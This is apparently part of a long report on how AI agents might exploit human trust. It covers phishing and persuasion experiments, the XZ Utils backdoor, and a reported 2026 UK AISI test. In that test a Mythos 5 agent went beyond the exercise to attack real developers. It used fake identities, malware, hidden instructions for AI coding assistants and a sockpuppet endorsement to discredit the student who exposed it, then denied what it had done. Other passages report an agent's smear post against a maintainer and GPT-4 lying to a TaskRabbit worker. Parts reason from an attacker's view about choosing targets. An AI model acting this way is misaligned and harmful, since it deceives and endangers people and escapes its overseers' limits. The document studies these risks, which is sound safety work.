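The tool clearly did better than the control email, but the comparison doesn't show how much the personal details helped, because the control email also had a different topic and supposed sender, and it began as ordinary spam.

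The tie between the tool and the experts is also hard to interpret. With about 25 people per group, either could really be much better than the other. According to an earlier version of *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), everyone in the expert group got the same email, which offered a research collaboration broad enough to suit them all. So one email written for the whole group did about as well as 26 emails tailored to individuals. A formatting error in the link affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those recipients clicked. Five of the other 13 recipients clicked (38%), though the difference could easily be chance.

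The participants had told the researchers their university and field, which helped the tool find the right person. It produced accurate and useful profiles in 88% of cases. In 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described somebody else. The participants were also expecting marketing emails based on the information they had given, which probably made them more likely to click than people who hadn't signed up for such emails.

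The researchers published a sample profile of one of themselves, and it has a section for colleagues. The tool was therefore collecting some of the relationships that an agent would need for a graph. But the experiment did not compare emails that mentioned a colleague with emails that didn't.

When participants explained their reactions, about 40% of the answers from the two groups that got the tool's emails mentioned personal relevance as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The most common reason for suspicion was the unfamiliar sender address.

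### What automation saves

Researching a person and writing to them by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes, while the tool did both for about four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but the estimate depends heavily on how they count the experts' time.

Their model assumes that each successful attack earns $136. In its middle scenario, 2.35% of clicks lead to a success, a rate borrowed from legitimate marketing. For someone who could otherwise earn the world's average wage, the profit from phishing is then $98 an hour with the tool and $1.20 with human experts. The model counts 30 minutes of work for each email the experts send, even though they wrote one email for their whole group of 24 recipients. Spreading the 30 minutes across the group would raise the experts' profit to about $80 an hour. Automation therefore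 saves much more when every recipient needs a separate email than when one email suits many people.

The estimate also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money and the risk of being reported. The researchers estimate that building the tool costs about $16,000, so in the middle scenario a criminal would have to target nearly 10,000 people to recover that cost. Someone with a ready-made tool could profit from targeting far fewer.

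### A test on a whole university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The experiment was part of the university's regular phishing training, so employees couldn't opt out. They were warned about it in advance, which probably made them more careful.

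The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 people. Most of these people got an email that language models had tailored to them, while 100 chosen at random got one that a researcher had tailored by hand. Everyone else got a generic email, either a password notice based on an old training template or a survey invitation written by a model.

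The paper's main finding is that tailoring by models almost tripled the click rate. But about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees on whom the researchers had found nothing, and those people clicked less often. The appendix allows a fairer comparison among people who had some public information:

| Email | Published click rate | Clicks per delivered email, staff with public information |
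|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 10.0% | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Tailored by hand | 24.2% | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |

The first row changes slightly because the published 10.0% divides clicks by emails sent, while the other published rates divide by emails delivered.

In this comparison, tailoring by models raised the click rate from 5.9% for the two generic emails combined to 10.4%, which is about 1.8 times as high, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 2.5. The tailored rate was about 1.5 times that of the model-written generic email alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Tailoring probably helps, but by less than the headline result.

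Some of the remaining difference may come from the topic. The models mostly wrote about subjects such as conferences, collaborations and seminars, which may attract university staff more than a survey or a password notice. In two earlier exercises at the same university, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked on generic password emails, so the click rate also depends somewhat on which generic email is used.

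### More information, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues expected that a longer profile would make for a more convincing email. They found the opposite:

| Length of profile | Tailored by models | Generic (both kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Tailoring roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles but made almost no difference for people with long ones. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as anyone else, which suggests that they aren't simply more cautious, although the numbers in the last column are small.

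The researchers think that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, which made the emails vaguer. Their measurements only weakly support this, since the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Alternatively, people with long profiles may often be prominent academics, who get so many conference invitations that they delete most of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

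Either way, an agent that builds its relationship graph from public sources may know the most about people who are not the best ones to approach.

### Invented senders

The models in this experiment made one choice that resembles part of target selection. For each recipient, a model used the recipient's profile to pick the most suitable sender from a list of a dozen. But the researchers had invented the senders and given them jobs at outside organisations, such as a conference or a training programme. The model was choosing a kind of stranger who might plausibly write to the recipient, with no information about whom the recipient trusted.

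The Indiana experiment with friends' names suggests that this could be a large omission. But it counted people who entered their passwords, not people who clicked, so its results can't be used to predict what a model would achieve with a real colleague's name.

Better writing may also have drawn more clicks. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of the hand-tailored emails, using the same invented senders and no more information than the models had. These emails drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients, with a confidence interval of about 17% to 34%. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the researchers chose them partly to protect the employees' data. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Heiding's group in which emails from GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44% and human-written ones up to 79%. A year later, the group's tool, using Claude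 3.5 Sonnet, matched the group's experts. Today's best models are much stronger than any of these, and would probably come closer to the 24.2% than the small models did, or exceed it.

The models' emails cost about $120 for all 4,010 people, or about three cents per email and 29 cents per click. Tailoring emails by hand took about 29 minutes of a person's time per click. When models write the emails, choosing recipients carefully saves almost nothing in writing costs, since an attacker who wrote to only the most promising tenth would save $108.

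### A week of conversation

An agent with enough time could earn the target's trust itself instead of using a colleague's name. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), a study of romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then talks them into a fake investment.

The participants, who came from a university community and its networks, agreed to chat with two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent told to deny being one. Both partners followed similar plans for building a friendship. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished it.

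The agent persuaded 46% of the 22 participants to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%, or about ten people against four. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, so some participants may have had more use for the agent's app. Installing an app is also a small favour compared with handing over life savings, which is what real scammers want.

Participants also rated how much they trusted each partner, and the agent scored significantly higher overall (p = 0.007). Its lead was clearest on emotional trust and feeling connected. It also scored higher on reliableness, which is closer to directed trust, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). People may therefore have liked the agent more without being much more willing to rely on it. Other research suggests that warmth may not reliably increase compliance. *Sensed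 but Not Told* (2026) cites two recent studies of conversations about charity, in which a more emotional or expressive style changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted with participants as part of their job. A professional scammer might have done better. The agent also had unlimited patience, and participants typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant described it as a very good listener. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which, but some had already installed its app.

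This experiment is relevant to whether an agent should use an existing relationship or create a new one. A week of friendly conversation takes an agent little effort, and it can hold many conversations at once. But the target may become suspicious during that week, and a new friend has no standing in the target's workplace. An agent that befriended Ines could probably get her to try an app more easily than it could get her to approve a payroll change.

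### How scammers choose

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them trafficking victims. The interviewees described how workers choose targets. Workers first message large numbers of people, then use the first few conversations to learn each person's job, family background and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply or remain doubtful.

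These scammers look for people who are wealthy, lonely and willing to talk, and they learn who fits from the replies they get. They don't need to know whom a target already trusts because they intend to gain that trust themselves. As in some lateral phishing attacks, much of the selection comes from who answers the crude first message.

Language models could make this sorting cheaper, but so far the scammers have mostly used them for other work. All 34 insiders interviewed since late 2024 reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly for translating messages, improving their style and drafting replies. None described a fully automated scam. Insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than paying for a model, and that senior staff take over for the last step, getting the money. Both could change as models become cheaper and better.

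### Does personal data make arguments more persuasive?

In phishing, personal details mainly make a message plausible. A biologist has more reason to open an invitation to a biology conference than one to a tax law conference. Persuasion researchers have instead tested whether a model argues better when given information about the person it is arguing with, and their results conflict.

The best-known evidence in favour of personalization comes from a trial by Salvi and colleagues (2025), first described in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). The trial compared people and models as debating opponents, with and without personal information about the participant. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had the participant's demographic details. But *Sensed but Not Told* describes the result as GPT-4 with those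 details outperforming human debaters. A comparison with humans reflects both the use of GPT-4 and its access to the data, so the 80% can't all be credited to the data.

Comparing tailored messages with good generic ones from the same kind of model isolates the effect of personal data much better. Hackenburg and Margetts made this comparison with GPT-4, using up to nine facts about each person. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the tailored messages were no more effective on average than a well-written generic message. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that Argyle and colleagues, using the older GPT-3, found only modest gains over a good generic message.

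A larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation: telling the model about the person's initial attitude, training it further, and having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes the resulting gain as comparatively small. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that the number of facts in the model's replies mattered more than personalisation.

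Other findings are more favourable to tailoring. *Tailored Truths* reports that Tappin and colleagues found messages matched to a few demographic traits 70% more effective than the single best message for everyone. In another experiment, ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality, even when readers knew that an AI had written them. Psychological details may be more useful than demographic ones, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers this explanation premature because the studies differ in many other ways.

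On balance, demographic details seem to add little to a strong generic argument from a capable model. This is consistent with the phishing results. Tomas's age and the party he votes for give a model few new reasons why he should approve a change to the payroll software, but his current project indicates what kind of request he would expect. If the model also had information that he takes Halvard's word on deadlines, it could make a deadline the reason for the request. None of these persuasion studies gave models information about whose word a person trusts.

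### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most research on personalisation measures opinions, but an agent that needs an approval or a password has to get somebody to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested effects on both opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the first experiment, these people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with a model about something unrelated. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

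The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was only 0.05. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that researchers who compare personalised with generic messages need to measure what people do. The finding that personal data adds little to an argument might not hold for requests.

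Two other results of these experiments matter for choosing targets. First, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signatures mainly among people who did. An agent trying to get people to act may therefore do best with those already inclined to agree. Second, the choice of strategy affected signatures fairly little. The worst of the eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 points and the best by 23.7. The researchers suggest that the harder problem for a persuader may be getting people to engage at all.

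These results suggest that whom an agent asks could matter more than how it phrases the request, but the evidence is indirect. Supporting a petition's cause differs from trusting a person, and the participants were paid to have the conversation. Signing a petition is also low-risk, and nobody had warned them to be wary of the request.

### Better than experts, but among strangers

A model that argues well might not need a trusted name to persuade someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

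| Human persuaders | Shift achieved by the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Training with the AI that had beaten the debaters did not significantly improve their results. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

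The models' advantage on policy questions came from how much they could write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while trained debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the advantage disappeared. The limit also cut the models' checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

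An agent that needs a quick approval would have little use for this advantage. Ines often approves Halvard's requests after a glance, and 37 claims about a small software change would probably make her look more closely. The advantage would help more with someone like Ruth, who reads everything and might be open to argument. But Ruth can check the claims against the code, while participants in the experiment couldn't easily check claims about national policy.

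All of the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and they cite research on texts between friends before the 2018 US elections as evidence that relationships can make messages unusually effective. An AI that beats a world-champion debater could still be less persuasive than a colleague. An agent could also write persuasively in that colleague's name, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

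### The untested choice

None of these experiments let a model choose targets by how much they trusted a named person. Heiding's tool worked through a list of volunteers, Czybik's models wrote to employees the researchers had assigned to them, and Gressel's agent talked to every participant. The persuasion studies assigned people to conversations at random, which was necessary to measure the effect of the conversation.

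A few studies have come close to parts of the problem. Bethany and colleagues, whose work Czybik and colleagues summarise, tested lateral phishing emails at a university and found that those written by a language model could match human-written ones. The experiment varied the writer of the email but did not tailor it to individual recipients. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had models write phishing emails from 200 public Instagram accounts, with references to the owners' interests and relationships. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also used public social media data and asked participants to rate how suspicious the emails seemed. For ethical reasons, the study did not send the emails to the people they described. Strangers can judge whether a mention of someone's friend sounds natural, but their ratings don't measure how the email would affect a person who trusts that friend.

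A direct test would have a model pick pairs of employees and colleagues in which it expected the colleague's name to make the employee more likely to agree to a request. Researchers would draw other pairs at random. In each set, half of the employees would get a harmless request that mentioned the colleague, and the other half would get the same request without the name. If the model were merely picking people who say yes to everyone, the employees it chose would agree more often than the random ones, whether or not the request included the name. If it had identified trust, adding the name would increase agreement more among the employees it chose than among the random ones.

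Suppose 10% of people comply in three of these four groups, and 15% comply in the group where the model chose the person and the request included the name. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 5,000 people. Czybik's exercise was larger, but its emails did not name anyone the employees knew.

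## Agents that targeted open-source maintainers

Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it, but a change enters the official version only if a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, accepts it. Many projects have just one or two maintainers, often unpaid, while thousands of companies may install whatever they release. An attacker who gets harmful code past a maintainer can reach all the project's users at once. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack.

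Maintainers also do much of their work in public, which leaves a better public record of who trusts whom than most other jobs do. On GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, an outsider can often see whose changes a maintainer has accepted, how long each change took to be accepted and what the two people said about it.

### The XZ Utils attack

People targeted open-source maintainers before AI agents did. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. The next year, several accounts with almost no other history online complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby.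 He gradually gave Jia Tan more control.

In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a back door that could have given its owner access to a great many servers. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found it a month later because logins on his machine were taking half a second too long.

The complaining accounts were probably sockpuppets, though nobody has publicly established who ran them. Whoever was behind the attack chose the target well, since XZ was widely used and its maintainer, Collin, was exhausted. But the attack took more than two years, and Jia Tan earned much of Collin's trust by doing good work. Piergiorgio Ladisa, who studies supply-chain security, told Reuters (2026) that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of attempts to trick maintainers.

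### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI found 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test, spread across 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
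| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are a poor guide to how often an agent would target a person. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and the runs were not fully independent because some agents found and reused accounts that others had left on GitHub.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, the agent, which ran on Mythos 5, searched the public internet for terms associated with the exercise's fictional setting. The search happened to lead it to two software developers unconnected to AISI. The agent concluded that a computer inside the simulated network would automatically install the next release of their software, so inserting harmful code into that release would give it access to the network.

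The agent collected the developers' email addresses, reviewed their activity on GitHub and opened accounts under invented names. It then proposed a change that looked like an ordinary bug fix but concealed harmful code. To get the change accepted, it wrote to the developers under other false names, and some of these messages carried harmful files. It also hid instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026), it switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke the language.

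Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted malware in the change while looking for projects to contribute to, and posted a public warning. The agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an engineer in Germany who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and thanked this engineer from its first account for the independent review.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent control of it, and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion. Then he repeated his warning. The agent edited its earlier posts, described the harmful code as an accident and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the change.

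AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It has found no real-world harm from them, but concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

### How the agent chose its target

The published evidence suggests that the agent chose people by their role. It first looked for software that might get it into the simulated network, then approached the people who could release that software. None of the published accounts describes the agent comparing how much different maintainers trusted anyone.

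The agent believed the project was connected to the exercise because of two coincidences. First, the project matched its search terms, but this was weak evidence because the agent had found the project by searching for those terms. Second, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the simulated network's record of recent lookups. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, that these were lookups of common services, including the developer's mail provider. The shared domain was therefore about as informative as two strangers both using Gmail.

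Wrong merges can spoil a relationship graph, and this false match similarly led the agent to waste many hours deceiving people who could not have helped it. Even if the maintainer had accepted the code, nothing inside the exercise would have installed it.

The agent may also have considered how approachable the maintainer was. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was a real person, 83% of its answers cited a profile that mentioned AI coding tools and 49% cited an invitation to contribute. Mythos 5 presented these as signs that the exercise's designers had planted the account. An attacker could also read them as signs that the maintainer welcomes code from strangers and lets software do part of the work. These answers came from later re-runs, so they don't establish why the agent chose this person in July.

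### Inventing people to trust

As far as the published accounts show, the agent made up its own endorsers rather than using anyone the maintainer already trusted. But Hyrax (2026) reports that the agent modelled some of its false identities on real contributors, which would come closer to using existing trust. AISI and Gooding describe the identities only as fake or fabricated, so Hyrax's claim needs better support.

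The project may have had little existing trust for an agent to exploit. In the answers that Järviniemi and colleagues collected, Mythos 5 described a project with no outside collaborators, whose owner proposed and accepted changes alone, often within a minute. A relationship graph of such a project has hardly any edges. The incident therefore doesn't show what an agent would do on a large project where dozens of people review each other's code. The project's releases had also been downloaded only a few times, so a successful attack would probably have reached few users.

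A sockpuppet can still persuade a maintainer it has no previous relationship with, because the maintainer may mistake its endorsement for an independent opinion. Suppose Demir's warning leaves the maintainer thinking there is a 50% chance the code is harmful, and an honest reviewer is five times as likely to approve safe code as harmful code. One honest endorsement should then lower the chance of harm to 17%, and a second, independent one should lower it to 4%. If the code's author wrote both, they should not change the maintainer's estimate at all, but a maintainer who believed they were independent would still lower it to 4%.

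We don't know whether the fake endorsement affected the maintainer, whom Reuters couldn't reach. It did affect Demir, even though he had read the code. The agent was trying to weaken his credibility as well as strengthen its own. Five experts told Reuters that the attempt to discredit him showed AI models could mount sophisticated efforts to trick people. An agent can target trust by trying to discredit somebody who is in its way, though most discussion of trust as a target is about finding somebody whose word carries weight.

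The agent also continued after Demir exposed it. This is only one case, but it fits the earlier argument that the risk of exposure may not deter an agent that is only trying to finish its task.

### Why it happened

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored their actions in real time.

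SC Media reports that agents on the harder of two exercises were also mistakenly given the prompt for the easier one. Gooding adds that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt wrongly put the intended way into the network off limits. The task therefore seemed impossible without breaking the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because AISI found similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

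Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. That is reasonable, since AISI had asked them to hack something and left the internet open. But the conditions explain attacks on computers better than they explain an invented reviewer arguing with a student. Anthropic had reported other incidents in which its models attacked real systems during exercises run without the usual filters. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, AISI noted that neither those incidents nor a similar one at OpenAI involved deceiving people. The agent in AISI's test also tried to hide what it had done, which Claude never did in Anthropic's incidents, according to the company's own assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

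Training may be part of the cause. According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has suggested that models learn separate habits for separate kinds of task. A model that recognises a hacking exercise may apply habits from training that rewarded only solving the exercise, without the caution it learned elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something similar, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test it.

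### Did it think the developers were real?

If the agent thought that the developers were characters in the exercise, its lies were more like moves in a game. The records from July contain evidence for and against this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real". But the agent also called the developers "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. These views are compatible, because the exercise's designers could have set up fake developers on the real GitHub.

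The Record also reports that a smaller model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning briefly stopped and said it would not help with social engineering. AISI thought this supported the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal now looks less significant, because Järviniemi and colleagues re-ran the incident with several models and found such refusals in 15% to 45% of the transcripts. A summariser that refuses to describe an attack is reacting to the attack, so its refusal doesn't show what the main model thought about the victim.

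Those re-runs provide better evidence. The researchers took the working notes the agent had written shortly before it submitted the harmful code, made them more neutral, and added up to 16 facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let Mythos 5 continue from there. Another AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nobody was at risk. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer.

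After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often attacked with notes that led them to predict real harm when asked. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly because it often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

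Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In some answers, it argued that a properly designed exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a real stranger. That assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. In other answers, it treated dates in 2026 as proof of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

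Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model tended to reach whatever conclusion let it carry on. They note that all the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was in fact real. Arguments that the maintainer was real were therefore more likely to be sound, and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easy to overlook.

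A better reason to accept their interpretation is that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, even though the new evidence mostly pointed the other way. The researchers tracked this change by questioning Mythos 5 after each step in the 25 runs with all 16 edits. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those runs and judged that the new information was evidence against any link to the exercise in 18 of them and evidence for a link in only one.

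None of this establishes what the agent believed in July, if "believed" is the right word. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, and its answers to questions may come from a different process than its actions. But the re-runs make an innocent mistake look less likely, and they suggest that giving an agent correct facts about a person may not be enough to protect that person.

### Would other models do the same?

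In a broader test, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a target that the agent was allowed to attack, and the agent learned at the start that earlier attempts had failed. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
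|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code, but its reasoning was mostly about practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it considered the attack wrong or out of bounds.

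The newer Anthropic models may have had low rates partly because they suspected they were being tested. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's own tests gave a less favourable result. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 about 30%. The gap between that 30% and AISI's 1% or less shows that such rates depend strongly on the scenario.

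Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the typical attack in more detail in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. GPT-6 Astra noticed that some software in the exercise had the same name as a real open-source project, or a similar name. It researched the project's maintainer, sometimes found other projects, and then chose which to attack. Again, it chose the person based on a supposed link to the task.

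In some runs it submitted harmless contributions before the harmful one, as Jia Tan had done. In others it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, as Mythos 5 had done with Demir. Models seem to find both methods without anyone suggesting them, though their training data may well have included accounts of XZ Utils.

In the ten scenarios that had most often led to misbehaviour in early testing, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Adding a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed was out of bounds reduced the number of runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

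These results need a serious qualification because, in the broader test, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had concluded that there was no maintainer to deceive. Souly and colleagues think this could account for some of the behaviour but still find it concerning. Their concern seems justified, since the Mythos 5 incident showed that a model's statement that no real person is involved is unreliable.

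### Reviews and consequences

AISI announced in August that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would review the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also said that the company planned to work with METR. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR and that the review is still to come. Anthropic and METR have agreed on a separate eight-week investigation of the company's own four incidents.

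*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which Anthropic published on 23 October 2026, confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and AISI shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is less reassuring than an independent review would be.

AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in these tests, and it began searching about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's testing before release. A pause is understandable after an attack on real people, but it meant that AISI couldn't look for the same behaviour in the next model until it was released.

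### Two agents outside the laboratory

In February 2026, two agents had already put pressure on maintainers or tried to win their business, outside any safety test.

One agent, using the name Kai Gritun, contributed code to open-source projects, and their maintainers accepted some of it. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, which draws on a report by the security company Socket, the agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting and cited its accepted contributions as credentials. Neither its GitHub profile nor its business website disclosed that it was an AI, but it revealed this when it wrote to Nolan Lawson, a maintainer who works for Socket.

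Kai Gritun's credentials were real, and so harder to dismiss than a sockpuppet's praise. A maintainer who checked would have found that other maintainers had accepted its work. There is no evidence that it submitted anything harmful, and offering to sell services is legal. But its case shows that an agent can quickly acquire the kind of record that Jia Tan built over years. Maintainers might reasonably give a contributor with such a record less scrutiny, so it matters that Kai Gritun did not disclose its identity.

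The other agent tried to contribute to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed its proposal because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent responded with a blog post that accused him of prejudice and used his public contributions as evidence of hypocrisy. It didn't need to choose a target, because Shambaugh was the person who had refused. It tried to damage other people's trust in him, as Mythos 5 later tried to do with Demir, and didn't rely on anyone trusting the agent itself. The post didn't get the code accepted, but a maintainer who expects a public attack after every refusal might refuse less often.

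We know much less about human involvement in these two cases than in AISI's. AISI had the agent's instructions and a full transcript, so it could establish that nobody had asked for deception. TechNadu reports that Kai Gritun acted without human intervention. But outsiders who see an agent's emails and code may not see its instructions, and somebody may have told Kai Gritun to find paying customers.

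The Decoder considers a human at least partly responsible in the Matplotlib case. The agent's operator later said anonymously that they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared. They also released the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down. If that account is true, the operator did not choose Shambaugh as a target, but did set up an agent that was likely to attack anyone who refused it.

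## Tests of agents that seek help from people

### The TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the evaluation team ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In the best-known part of the test, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and got him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a vision impairment.

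The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* is so short that a reader could easily think hiring someone was the model's own idea. A longer account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, gives the people involved a much larger part:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person | The researchers, in their instructions |
| Providing a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | The researchers |
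| Describing the job and offering $20 | GPT-4 |
| Picking a worker from the site's list | GPT-4 |
| Clicking and typing in the browser | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Returning to the worker when a new CAPTCHA appeared | GPT-4, after a researcher inserted a hint |
| Claiming a vision impairment | GPT-4 |

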